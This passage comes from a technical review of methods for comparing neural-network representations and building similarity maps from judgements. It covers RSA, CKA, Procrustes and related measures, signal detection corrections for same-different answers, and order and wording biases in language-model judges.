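Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The corrections among the other errors suggest that the probe misses some evidence or that the extra attention sometimes produces the right answer by luck.

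### Colour comparisons that follow the activations

For colour, answers and activations agree much better. Savietto and colleagues used their averaging method to compute directions for 100 hues from pictures of single shapes. They then showed the three models a picture with 4 to 12 coloured squares and asked which square was most similar to a target colour. They measured a model's confidence as its score for the chosen square minus its average score for the others. To predict this confidence from the activations, they took the cosine similarity between the directions for the chosen colour and the target, minus the average similarity for the other squares. The predictions correlated with the measured confidence at .78 to .84. Replacing cosine similarity with closeness in hue on a standard colour wheel lowered the correlations to .60 to .66.

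However, hue on a colour wheel is a weak baseline. Equal steps around the wheel don't look equally large to people, and Savietto and colleagues assumed that similarity falls linearly with distance in hue, whereas the similarity between their directions fell along a curve. A colour space based on human judgements, or a better-fitting curve, might have matched the activations more closely.

The directions also predicted errors in a different task, in which the models were asked whether a picture of up to 40 shapes contained a particular target, such as a purple heart. When the target was present, accuracy fell as the most similar other shape became more similar to it, with correlations of −.90 to −.97 over groups of trials. Altering the activations along such directions also changed the colours that models reported, so the link between activations and answers is at least partly causal.

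The activations outperformed hue almost entirely in predicting confidence. They predicted which square a model chose in 70% to 75% of trials, and hue did so in 67% to 72%, so the researchers could hardly have told the two apart from the choices alone. Recording the scores for all the options, if the model provides them, is therefore worthwhile when building a map from a model's answers. Scores can't recover everything, though. In Zhang's experiment with exact copies, a classifier that used all four letters' scores still did much worse than the probe.

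## Comparison with other measures of representational similarity

Most of the studies described so far used RSA to compare a model's answers with its activations, or a network with people. According to *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), there are over 100 methods for comparing representations. The choice of method matters because each one ignores certain differences between two layers and weights some pairs of inputs more than others.

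### Three inputs in two layers

Suppose one layer has a single unit, whose activations for three inputs are 0, 3 and 30. In another network, the activations for the same inputs are 0, 30 and 33:

```
1--2--------------------------3

1-----------------------------2--3
```

For the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, the distances are 3, 30 and 27 in the first layer and 30, 33 and 3 in the second, which gives a correlation of about −0.33. If inputs up to 2 apart count as "same", every pair is "different" in both layers, so the two sets of answers are identical even though input 2 is close to input 1 in the first layer and to input 3 in the second. A threshold of 5 would have revealed this difference, because the only "same" pair would be 1–2 in the first layer and 2–3 in the second.

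RSA's result can also depend on whether researchers correlate the distances or their ranks. Many use the ranks, and for these two layers the rank correlation is +0.50.

### Four measures computed from activations

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for another layer. We first subtract each column's mean from its entries. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines more than 30 measures in similar terms, including the four below.

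Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

We get the same numerator by multiplying the dot product of each pair of inputs in the first layer by their dot product in the second, then adding up the results. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but uses dot products instead of distances. Its values range from 0 to 1.

Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one layer until it fits the other as closely as possible, and then measures the remaining gap:

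d = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

Researchers often scale both layers to length 1 first, so that overall size doesn't matter. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) treats the resulting distance as one of a family of shape distances that differ in which transformations they permit. Permitting only a reordering of the units gives a stricter distance. Equalising the variance in all directions beforehand gives a looser one, which doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation. All of these distances obey the triangle inequality, unlike the usual RSA and CKA scores, so researchers can safely use them to draw maps in which each point is a whole network.

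Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of one layer's units predict the other layer's activations:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖², over all tables of weights W

The linear regression score depends on which layer is used to predict the other. Suppose layer X encodes only an object's size, and layer Y encodes size and colour, which are uncorrelated, in two units of equal variance. Y then predicts X perfectly, but X explains only half the variance in Y. This asymmetry also explains why sources differ on which transformations leave the score unchanged. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) lists any invertible linear transformation, which is correct if the transformation is applied to the predicting layer. Klabunde and colleagues list only shifts, rotations and changes of overall scale, which leave the score unchanged when applied to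 either layer. A layer with more units than there are inputs can usually predict anything perfectly on those inputs, so researchers should test the predictions on new ones.

Neighbour overlap compares only the k nearest neighbours of each input:

overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of i's nearest neighbours in the first layer and N_Y(i) the set in the second. A variant called Jaccard similarity divides by the number of inputs in either set. If two layers share 5 of an input's 10 neighbours, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

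### What each measure counts

The last column of this table gives each measure's score for the two layers with three inputs. The Procrustes score is the correlation between the layers after the best rotation.

| Measure | What it needs | What doesn't affect it | Pairs with most weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Two dissimilarity matrices | Rotation, shift, overall scale | Far | −.33 (ranks: .50) |
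| CKA | Activations or their dot products | Rotation, shift, overall scale | Far | .41 |
| Procrustes | Activations or map coordinates | Rotation, and usually shift and overall scale | Far, but less than in CKA | .64 |
| Linear predictivity | Activations | Any invertible linear transformation of the predicting layer | Far pairs in the predicted layer | .41 |
| Neighbour overlap | Each input's k nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the same neighbours | Near | .67 (k = 1) |
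| Same-different agreement | Answers, or activations if a formula judges | Anything that moves no pair across the threshold | Near the threshold | 1.00 |

The scores have different scales, so .67 for neighbour overlap isn't better than .64 for Procrustes. With three inputs and k = 1, unrelated layers would have an overlap of .50 on average.

Same-different answers require the least access to the model, since they can be collected from one that only returns text, but they also preserve the least information about its representations. With a fixed threshold, they depend on the overall scale of the distances, because doubling every distance can turn "same" into "different". Setting the threshold at a percentile of each layer's distances removes this dependence. Graded discrimination probabilities are informative over a wider range of distances than same-different answers.

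CKA gives distant inputs more weight than Procrustes does because it squares the shared variation. Suppose two layers each have two uncorrelated units, with variances of 9 and 1. If the layers share only the high-variance unit, CKA is 0.99 and the Procrustes correlation is 0.90. If they share only the low-variance unit, the scores are 0.01 and 0.10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit and good linear prediction. Good linear prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA, since stretching a layer in one direction changes the distances between inputs but leaves the layer just as predictive.

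The measures often agree when the differences between representations are large. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations similarly, but much of that agreement came from the gap between trained models and controls. Agreement was markedly lower among the 16 representations that weren't controls. The paper also found that choices within a measure, such as the distance and the type of correlation in RSA, can matter more than the choice of measure.

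### Agreement about neighbours and about distances

Far pairs dominate most scores partly because there are so many of them. In a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 equally large classes, only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.9%, share a class. A measure that averages over all pairs may therefore change little even when the photographs within each class are completely rearranged.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two distant clusters. Shuffling the points inside one cluster leaves CKA close to 1. Neighbour overlap is also 1 if k, the number of neighbours compared, is large enough to include the whole cluster. In another example, a cluster moves from beside one cluster to beside another, and neighbour overlap doesn't change because every point keeps its neighbours.

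Soares and colleagues propose counting the share of triplets for which two layers agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third. This share is about 0.5 for unrelated layers and is less sensitive to outliers than CKA. As they moved 2% of the inputs farther away, CKA eventually fell almost to zero, but the share of matching triplets can't fall below about 94%, because that many triplets contain none of the moved inputs. A judge's triplet choices can be scored this way without building a map. By their formula, about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the share to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

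Measures also differ in the score they give unrelated layers. For two layers of 1,024 units with independent random activations, compared on 1,024 inputs, CKA is about 0.5 and neighbour overlap with k = 10 is about 0.01. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that chance similarity affects the claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that representations become more alike as networks become more capable, even between vision and language models. More capable networks tend to have wider layers, which raises the CKA expected by chance, and more layers, which raises the score of the best-matching pair.

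Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. They repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption, and counted only the part of each score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from .86 to .45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes from .89 to .39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near .85. The representations of more capable models were more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart inputs are, even at short range.

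That is encouraging for same-different judgements, which mainly record which inputs are near each other, but the trend in neighbour overlap also has limits. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the trend weakens when the neighbours come from a much larger collection than the original 1,024 items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement between models weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly, both among neighbours and across the whole set.

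### Counting the noise

None of these measures accounts for noise, on which discrimination depends. Suppose that in each of two networks, a unit's average activation is 0 for one input and 1 for another. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first network and 1 in the second. An ideal observer who sees a single response can identify the input almost always in the first network but only 69% of the time in the second. Any measure that uses only the average activations scores the two networks as a perfect match.

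Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, extend shape distances to noisy responses. For Gaussian noise, the squared difference between two networks' responses to one input is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + min ‖Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½U‖², over all rotations and reflections U

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average responses, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the noise. The method averages this quantity over all inputs, searches for the rotation of one network's units that makes the average smallest, and takes the square root. In the example, the averages match and the standard deviations differ by 0.9, so the distance is 0.9.

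Duong and colleagues tested the method on 99 artificial networks with two units and five inputs. All had the same average responses, apart from a random rotation, but each had one of nine noise strengths and one of eleven noise correlations between the units. Multidimensional scaling of the new distances placed the networks on a grid of strength and correlation, which RSA and CKA could not recover. Using the noise term alone also failed, because a rotation by 90 degrees turns a positive correlation into a negative one, so the average responses are needed to fix the orientation.

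The distance is still not a measure of discriminability. If two inputs differ along one direction and the noise is entirely perpendicular to it, the noise doesn't hinder discrimination, but changing its strength increases the distance. For a deterministic network, the noise term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary Procrustes analysis.

### Playing down exact distances

Like same-different answers, topological RSA ignores differences among very large distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte, in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, replace each distance d by

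- 0 if d is at most a lower threshold l
- (d − l) / (u − l) if d is between l and an upper threshold u
- 1 if d is at least u

They then compare the transformed matrices as in RSA. With l = 2 and u = 12, the distances 3, 30 and 27 in the first example become 0.1, 1 and 1, and those in the second layer become 1, 1 and 0.1. The correlation changes from −0.33 to −0.50 because the transformation removes the small differences between 27, 30 and 33. If l and u are almost equal, the matrix is practically a table of same-different answers.

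To measure how much information thresholding the distances loses, Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 pictures. They tried to identify which of eight brain areas a person's matrix came from by comparing it with each area's average matrix from the other people. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, but many other settings did about as well, including the full distances. Nearly binary matrices were not significantly worse than nearly complete ones. Accuracy fell when both thresholds were low, which is also why the threshold of 2 failed in the three-input example.

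They found similar results when they identified layers across ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, except that the full distances did better when they added substantial noise to the matrices. Topological RSA matched ordinary RSA but did not improve on it. This suggests that same-different judgements with a threshold in the middle of the range lose little of the information that distinguishes one layer from another.

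Lin and Kriegeskorte also tried a version that sums the transformed distances along the shortest chain of inputs, much like Fechnerian scaling. Its accuracy fell steeply as l rose, because steps shorter than l counted as zero, so entire chains of them had zero length.

Chains are useful when the inputs lie on a curved surface. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the sheet are equal in both, but the two are very different under Procrustes and CKA. Their own method compares how strongly two networks stretch each small change to an input, which is the information in the Fisher metric when the noise is equal in all units. If λ is the ratio of the two networks' squared sensitivities in a given direction, the difference at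 one input is 1 − √(smallest λ / largest λ). For a network with sensitivities of 3 and 1 to two pixels and another with 1 and 3, the ratios are 9 and 1/9, and the difference is 0.89. The method separated networks that had learned new features from networks that had mostly kept their initial ones, although the two kinds scored as highly similar on common measures. It requires the networks' derivatives, so it can't be used when only same-different judgements are available.

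### Benchmarks for the measures

We have no independently known similarity to check a measure against, so Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built six situations in *ReSi* where one can reason about what the right answer should be. They applied 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

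Two of the tests use networks that differ only in their random starting point, and check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three tests group networks by how many of their training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks in the same group than to networks in different groups. The last test checks whether layers of a network are less similar the further apart they are.

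The table shows the results for one image classifier, ResNet18, where 1 is the best possible score in every row.

| Test | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Linear predictivity | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | .06 | .36 | .21 | .19 | −.11 |
| Difference in outputs | .12 | .30 | .24 | .21 | .36 |
| Random labels | .75 | 1.00 | .72 | .91 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
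| Altered training inputs | .98 | .90 | .71 | .94 | .79 |
| Distance between layers | .97 | .87 | .55 | .55 | .55 |

No measure was best for every kind of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for images, although researchers seldom use it for them. The scores also depended on how the data were prepared. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale the layers to the same size scored .49 and .86 on random labels with the language model BERT.

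A measure can correctly describe how networks arrange their inputs and still score low in the first two rows, because networks with the same outputs can arrange their inputs differently. ReSi reduces this problem by using the last hidden layer, but doesn't remove it.

### Separating families of networks

Wu and colleagues tested whether networks in the same family score as more similar than networks in different families under each of several measures. They used 35 image networks in six families, which differed in architecture and in whether training used labels. The measures included RSA, Procrustes, linear predictivity and soft matching. Soft matching pairs individual units across two networks but lets one unit divide its weight among several in the other network.

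| | RSA | Soft matching | Procrustes | Linear predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | .93 | .90 | .90 | .81 |
| Gap in standard deviations (d′) | 3.95 | 3.59 | 3.03 | 2.02 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random pair from the same family gets a higher similarity than a random pair from different families, so guessing would give .50. The three measures that fit one network to another separated the families better when they allowed a more restricted set of transformations. Avitan and Golan's simulations showed the same pattern.

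But separating families probably isn't the right test. A procedure that looked up each network's architecture and training would get a perfect score without measuring any representation. The families are also partly a matter of choice. The convolutional networks trained without labels were all versions of ResNet-50, but a ResNet-50 trained with labels was put in a different family, with AlexNet and the VGG networks. The test therefore counts it as an error if a measure rates a ResNet-50 trained with labels as more similar to one trained without them than to a VGG, even though it may be. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that representations from different families can converge.

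All 35 networks were trained on the same photographs, so much of the information in their layers may be the same. High linear predictivity scores across families would then be correct. The measure's lower result shows that it is less useful for telling networks apart, but not necessarily worse at finding shared information. RSA ranked first here but didn't stand out in ReSi, which is another reason not to treat either ranking as general.

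### Matching the measure to the question

Same-different judgements suit questions about particular inputs, such as whether a network treats a photograph and an altered copy as equivalent, or how large a change must be to affect the answer. To compare two models that return only text, researchers can count matching triplets or use RSA on the answers.

Linear predictivity, measured in both directions, is appropriate for testing whether a later layer could extract the same information from either of two representations, because a later layer can undo a linear transformation. Soft matching suits the narrower question of whether individual units correspond. RSA and CKA are reasonable for comparing the overall arrangement of the inputs if the researcher also reports scores for shuffled inputs. Procrustes distances are better for mapping a large collection of networks, and the stochastic version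 is better still if the networks' responses are noisy.

Neighbour overlap suits applications that retrieve or group similar inputs, where long distances don't matter. Topological RSA suits predictions about how the parts of a representation connect. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns at every angle. One would expect the representations of these patterns to form a closed ring, but not necessarily a perfect circle, because the network may distinguish some angles more finely than others.

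Two measures together can show how two layers differ. If each layer predicts the other almost perfectly on new inputs but CKA is low, they contain the same information with some directions stretched. If neighbour overlap is high but RSA is low, the layers probably form the same small groups of inputs but arrange those groups differently.

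## Sources of error in the judgements and how to check for them

RSA and the other measures don't correct for errors in the dissimilarity matrices. When a matrix is built from same-different judgements, each number in it depends on how readily the judge says "different" as well as on how far apart the inputs are. Psychologists separate these two influences with signal detection theory, which models each answer as a decision based on noisy evidence.

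### A noisy comparison and a criterion

Suppose each input produces an internal value with some random noise. The judge compares the two values and answers "different" if the gap between them, in either direction, exceeds a criterion k. If the average values are d apart and each has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of √2, and

P("different") = Φ((d − k)/√2) + Φ((−d − k)/√2)

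where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the resulting discrimination probabilities for two criteria.

| Distance d | Criterion of 1 | Criterion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical inputs) | 48% | 16% |
| 1 | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 8 | over 99.9999% | 99.999% |

At a distance of 1, the judge answers "different" in 58% of trials with one criterion and 26% with the other, although the representation is the same. Trials with identical inputs reveal which criterion the judge is using, because the distance in those trials is zero. If F is the share of identical pairs that the judge calls different, then

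k = √2 Φ⁻¹(1 − F/2)

and the first formula can then be solved for d. A judge with 48% and 58% has a criterion of 1, a judge with 16% and 26% has a criterion of 2, and both give a distance of 1. Subtracting F from the other rates, as Fechnerian scaling does, removes only part of the bias. At a distance of 4, it leaves 50 percentage points for the first judge and 76 for the second.

Zheng, Shamsi and Wayland (2026), in *Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin*, used these formulas with 32 speakers of a dialect in which the sounds n and l have partly merged. Half of each person's 240 trials repeated the same sound. The listeners distinguished n from l better before the vowel i than before a. Their bias was similar for both vowels, so a greater readiness to say "different" doesn't explain the result. Many studies of speech use the shortcut Φ⁻¹(H)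 − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the share of different pairs called different, but that formula is meant for tasks with one stimulus per trial. For the two judges above, it gives 0.25 and 0.35, although the true distance is 1. sensR's *Computation of tau and dprime for same different test* describes a function that does the correct calculation, estimating the criterion and the distance, with their uncertainties, from the four counts of answers.

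The estimated distance also depends on how the judge reaches a decision, as *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* points out. A judge might compare two values, or it might label each input, for example as a dog or a cat, and answer "different" when the labels differ. Suppose a judge answers "different" for 73% of different pairs and 27% of identical pairs. The estimated distance is 2.4 if the judge compares values, but 2.0 if it compares labels and the boundary between the labels lies halfway between the two inputs.

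The answers can rule out some of these rules. If a judge compares equally noisy values, it should be wrong equally often on every identical pair. If it compares labels, using the same boundary for both inputs, its answers should not depend on the order of the inputs. Rothkopf's Morse listeners fit neither rule, because their error rate on identical pairs varied from letter to letter and their answers depended on order.

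The bottom rows of the table show why far pairs carry almost no information. In 10,000 trials with a criterion of 1, the judge would answer "same" about twice at a distance of 6 and almost certainly never at 8. If the judge never answers "same", the formula gives an infinite distance. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a common correction, adding 0.5 to each count of answers and 1 to each total. With a criterion of 1, a pair that the judge always calls different then gets a distance of 4.6 after 100 trials and 5.7 after 1,000, solely because the number of trials differs. Very close pairs are difficult too, since a distance of 0.5 raises the rate of "different" answers only from 48% to 51%.

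An odd-one-out task doesn't need a criterion for how different two stimuli must be to count as "different". *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of noisy model to trials with two copies of one stimulus and one of another. The judge picks the internal value farthest from the other two, with distances measured relative to the noise. In more than one dimension, the probability of a correct choice has no simple formula. The paper's approximation cut the time to fit a model of colour discrimination from 44 minutes to 0.3 seconds, with a smaller error. The task still can't distinguish large differences from even larger ones once the judge is always right.

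### Wording, order and answer format

Language models also have biases that depend on how the question is asked. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured these in ten recent models by asking about moral dilemmas in equivalent ways, such as whether the model approved of an action or opposed it.

The same method works for similarity judgements. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 50% of trials when asked whether two pictures are different, and "no" in 70% when asked whether they are the same. The average, 60%, estimates how often the model judges them different. The 20-point gap is a bias towards "no", or 0.2 on Huang's scale, where 1 is the largest possible bias.

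Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.91 on this scale, with 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", but it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when Huang labelled the answers A and B. Reversing the printed order of the options cannot reveal this kind of pull, but asking both "same?" and "different?" and averaging the results largely cancels it.

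The direction of the bias is too unpredictable for a standard correction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier models leaned towards answering "no" in English, whatever "no" meant, and showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes".

Moral dilemmas may exaggerate these effects, since a model without a settled view is probably easier to sway, but order also affects answers to factual questions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. Of the superficial cues tested, name order had the strongest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Models were also about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be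 right when the larger item was the more famous one. Swapping the names cancels the effect of order but not of fame, so fame could appear on a map as if it were part of how the model represents length.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), between 24% and just over 45% of models' judgements about which of two texts was more relevant were inconsistent when the order of the texts was swapped. The models' confidence was little help in detecting errors. Gemma's, for example, averaged .979 for correct judgements and .964 for incorrect ones.

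If a model provides probabilities, researchers should average them over both orders before choosing an answer. Suppose a model prefers text A to text B with a probability of 90% in one order and 40% in the other. Choosing an answer for each order produces a tie, but the average of 65% favours text A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, with a three-point answer scale, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on one benchmark and from 57.5% to 78.1% on another, although the mean squared error rose slightly.

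Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses to a task was better. On average, 13.6% of the answers differed from the most common one. Answers were stable on most of the 29 tasks, but on 28% of the tasks more than 20% of them differed. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. The order of the responses varied between repeats, so some of this instability may come from the order. The models are also old and the responses were deliberately close in quality, so 11 is a rough guide at best.

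A model's answers can be stable when the same prompt is repeated and still depend on the wording. In Yagubyan's study, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority answer in 25% of the cases tested. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that some models chose very different lists of genes after a small change in wording, even when repeating each wording gave nearly the same list.

Similarity scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, asked seven models to score pairs of documents that differed in one sentence. When the change was a negation, Gemma 4's average score was 81 out of 100. Removing the prompt's descriptions of the score ranges raised the average to 91, while using a standard rubric that emphasises equivalence lowered it to 64. The format also limits which scores a model uses. For negated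 sentences, 78% of GPT-4o's scores were one of six numbers at the boundaries between the described ranges, so a map built from them would show many pairs as equally distant when they are not.

Some results did not change with the rewording. Negation always lowered the scores most, followed by changing a name and then swapping "and" with "or". Non-metric scaling, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities, is therefore safer here than metric scaling.

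A fourth prompt asked Gemma to list the facts in each document, and a program then computed how much the two lists overlapped. Identical documents scored only 58 on average because Gemma listed the facts differently each time. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons. Testing a few identical pairs first would have exposed the problem.

### How the task changes the map

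Even when a judge has none of these biases, the map can change with the task. Victor and Conte (2025), in *Task-dependent modulation of similarity judgments*, showed five people black-and-white textures that varied in brightness and in several kinds of pattern. In each of 1,000 trials, a participant ranked eight textures by their similarity to a ninth. In one experiment participants could use any criterion, and in the other they were asked to consider only brightness.

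The brightness judgements gave a map with many dimensions, although Victor and Conte had expected only one. Compared with the map from the free task, the brightness axis was longer, some other axes were shorter, and the space was less curved. Two newcomers who did the brightness task first gave similar results, so a habit carried over from the free task doesn't explain why the other dimensions remained.

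In earlier work, the same researchers found that the space for clearly visible differences was a stretched and bent version of the space for barely visible ones. This supports the objection to Fechner that equally noticeable steps need not be equally large. The brightness study is small, but it suggests that telling a judge to consider one property changes how much weight each property gets without removing the influence of the others. A researcher who asks a model to compare objects only by size should therefore check whether the kind of object still affects the answers, as it did in Studdiford and colleagues' experiment with round objects.

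### Errors in analysing the pairs

The 190 pairs formed by twenty items are not independent observations, because each item appears in 19 of them. Suppose one item is far from all the others in both of two systems, and the other 19 are all equally far apart. The two dissimilarity matrices then correlate perfectly, and an ordinary significance test would give an extremely small p-value, even though the agreement concerns a single item.

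The Mantel test, published in 1967, shuffles the items instead of the pairs. It reorders the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way, recomputes the correlation and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original. In the example, the unusual item returns to its own place in one shuffle out of 20, so the p-value is about .05.

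Running more trials on the same inputs doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only a few inputs. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, but the main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, so the confidence intervals come from resampling the dilemmas.

Cosine similarities between activations can also be misleading, which is why Schiekiera and colleagues first subtracted the average vector, a step called mean-centring. Suppose four inputs have activations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The cosine similarity is .98 for the first two and .99 for the first and third, so all four inputs look nearly identical. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0, 0), from each changes these values to −1 and 0. Mean-centring doesn't affect straight-line distances.

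Mean-centring removes only what the inputs have in common. If the first unit varied strongly between inputs, for example with sentence length, it would still dominate the cosines. The mean also depends on the chosen inputs, so adding new ones changes every cosine.

A good fit to the answers used to build a map is weak evidence for its dimensions, because adding dimensions never makes the best possible fit worse. With 20 items, 19 dimensions can reproduce any ranking of the 190 distances between them, even a random one. This is possible because adding the same large enough number to every squared distance preserves the ranking and gives distances that a set of points can have.

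Researchers can instead add dimensions only until the map stops getting better at predicting answers left out of the fitting. All repeats of a comparison, in both orders, must be left out together, or the map will be tested on comparisons that were effectively used to fit it. The d·n·log n rule, which Studdiford and colleagues also use, gives a rough upper limit on the number of dimensions the data can support. Their 35,000 choices about 128 objects would support about 39. The rule doesn't measure how many dimensions the representation has, and using too few can hide a real property, as happened with the hues of the rocks.

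Finally, the choice of items can make two networks' dissimilarity matrices correlate even when the networks respond to different features. If a set contains animals photographed on grass and vehicles photographed on roads, a network that responds only to the background and one that responds only to the object would have similar matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) created an extreme case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes and another on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position revealed the class. They placed the pixels so that classes close together in the first network also had pixels close together.

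The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower with other pixel positions or on images without the pixel. With a similar manipulation, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

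Dujmović and colleagues arranged these coincidences deliberately, but they argue that milder ones are likely in ordinary image sets, because animals resemble one another more than they resemble vehicles in shape, colour and texture. The Mantel test doesn't detect this problem, because the correlation between the matrices is real. Only items that separate the properties, such as vehicles on grass, can show which property a network uses.

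### Checking a map

Researchers have to plan most checks for these errors before collecting the answers. The trials should include identical pairs, repeats of at least some comparisons, both orders, and two or more wordings, including both "same?" and "different?". If the map changes more between wordings than between repeats, collecting more answers with one wording won't make it more reliable. For models that can explain their choice, Huang suggests letting the model answer freely and having a second model record the decision. When models from two different families recorded the decisions, they agreed in 99.3% of cases.

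Researchers should hold out some answers for choosing the number of dimensions and some items for testing the interpretation. If a direction on the map seems to represent size, it should also order the held-out items by size, including items whose size is unrelated to their kind or fame.

The next check is to run the analysis on simulated data with a known geometry and see whether it recovers that geometry. Suppose three inputs lie on a line at 0, 6 and 14, and a simulated judge with a criterion of 1 compares each pair 1,000 times. The judge will usually call all three pairs different in every trial. After the usual correction for rates of 100%, each estimated distance is 5.7, and the map shows an equilateral triangle instead of a line. If the inputs are instead spaced 2 units apart from 0 to 14, the judge calls neighbours different in 78% of trials. Their estimated distances are then close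 to 2, and the seven steps add up to about 14, provided that the researcher leaves out the saturated comparisons between inputs that are further apart.

The simulated judge should have the same criterion, order effects and variability as the real one. Running the analysis on random answers is also useful, because it shows how much structure the analysis finds where there is none. Recovering the simulated judge's representation shows that the method works for a judge of the assumed kind, but not that the real judge is of that kind. Patterns in the real judge's errors can help to check that assumption.

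Where activations are available, researchers can compare them with the map using RSA and a Mantel test. If they report the best of many layers, they should also pick the best layer in every shuffle, since the highest of 40 correlations can be large by chance. They should check whether the activations predict how often each answer is given, as well as which answer is most common. For the word triplets that Linhardt and colleagues studied, how clearly a model's activations favoured one word over the other correlated only weakly (below .4) with how far people agreed, even in models whose activations usually matched the majority. Activations can therefore predict the most common answer without predicting the discrimination probabilities used to calculate a map's distances.
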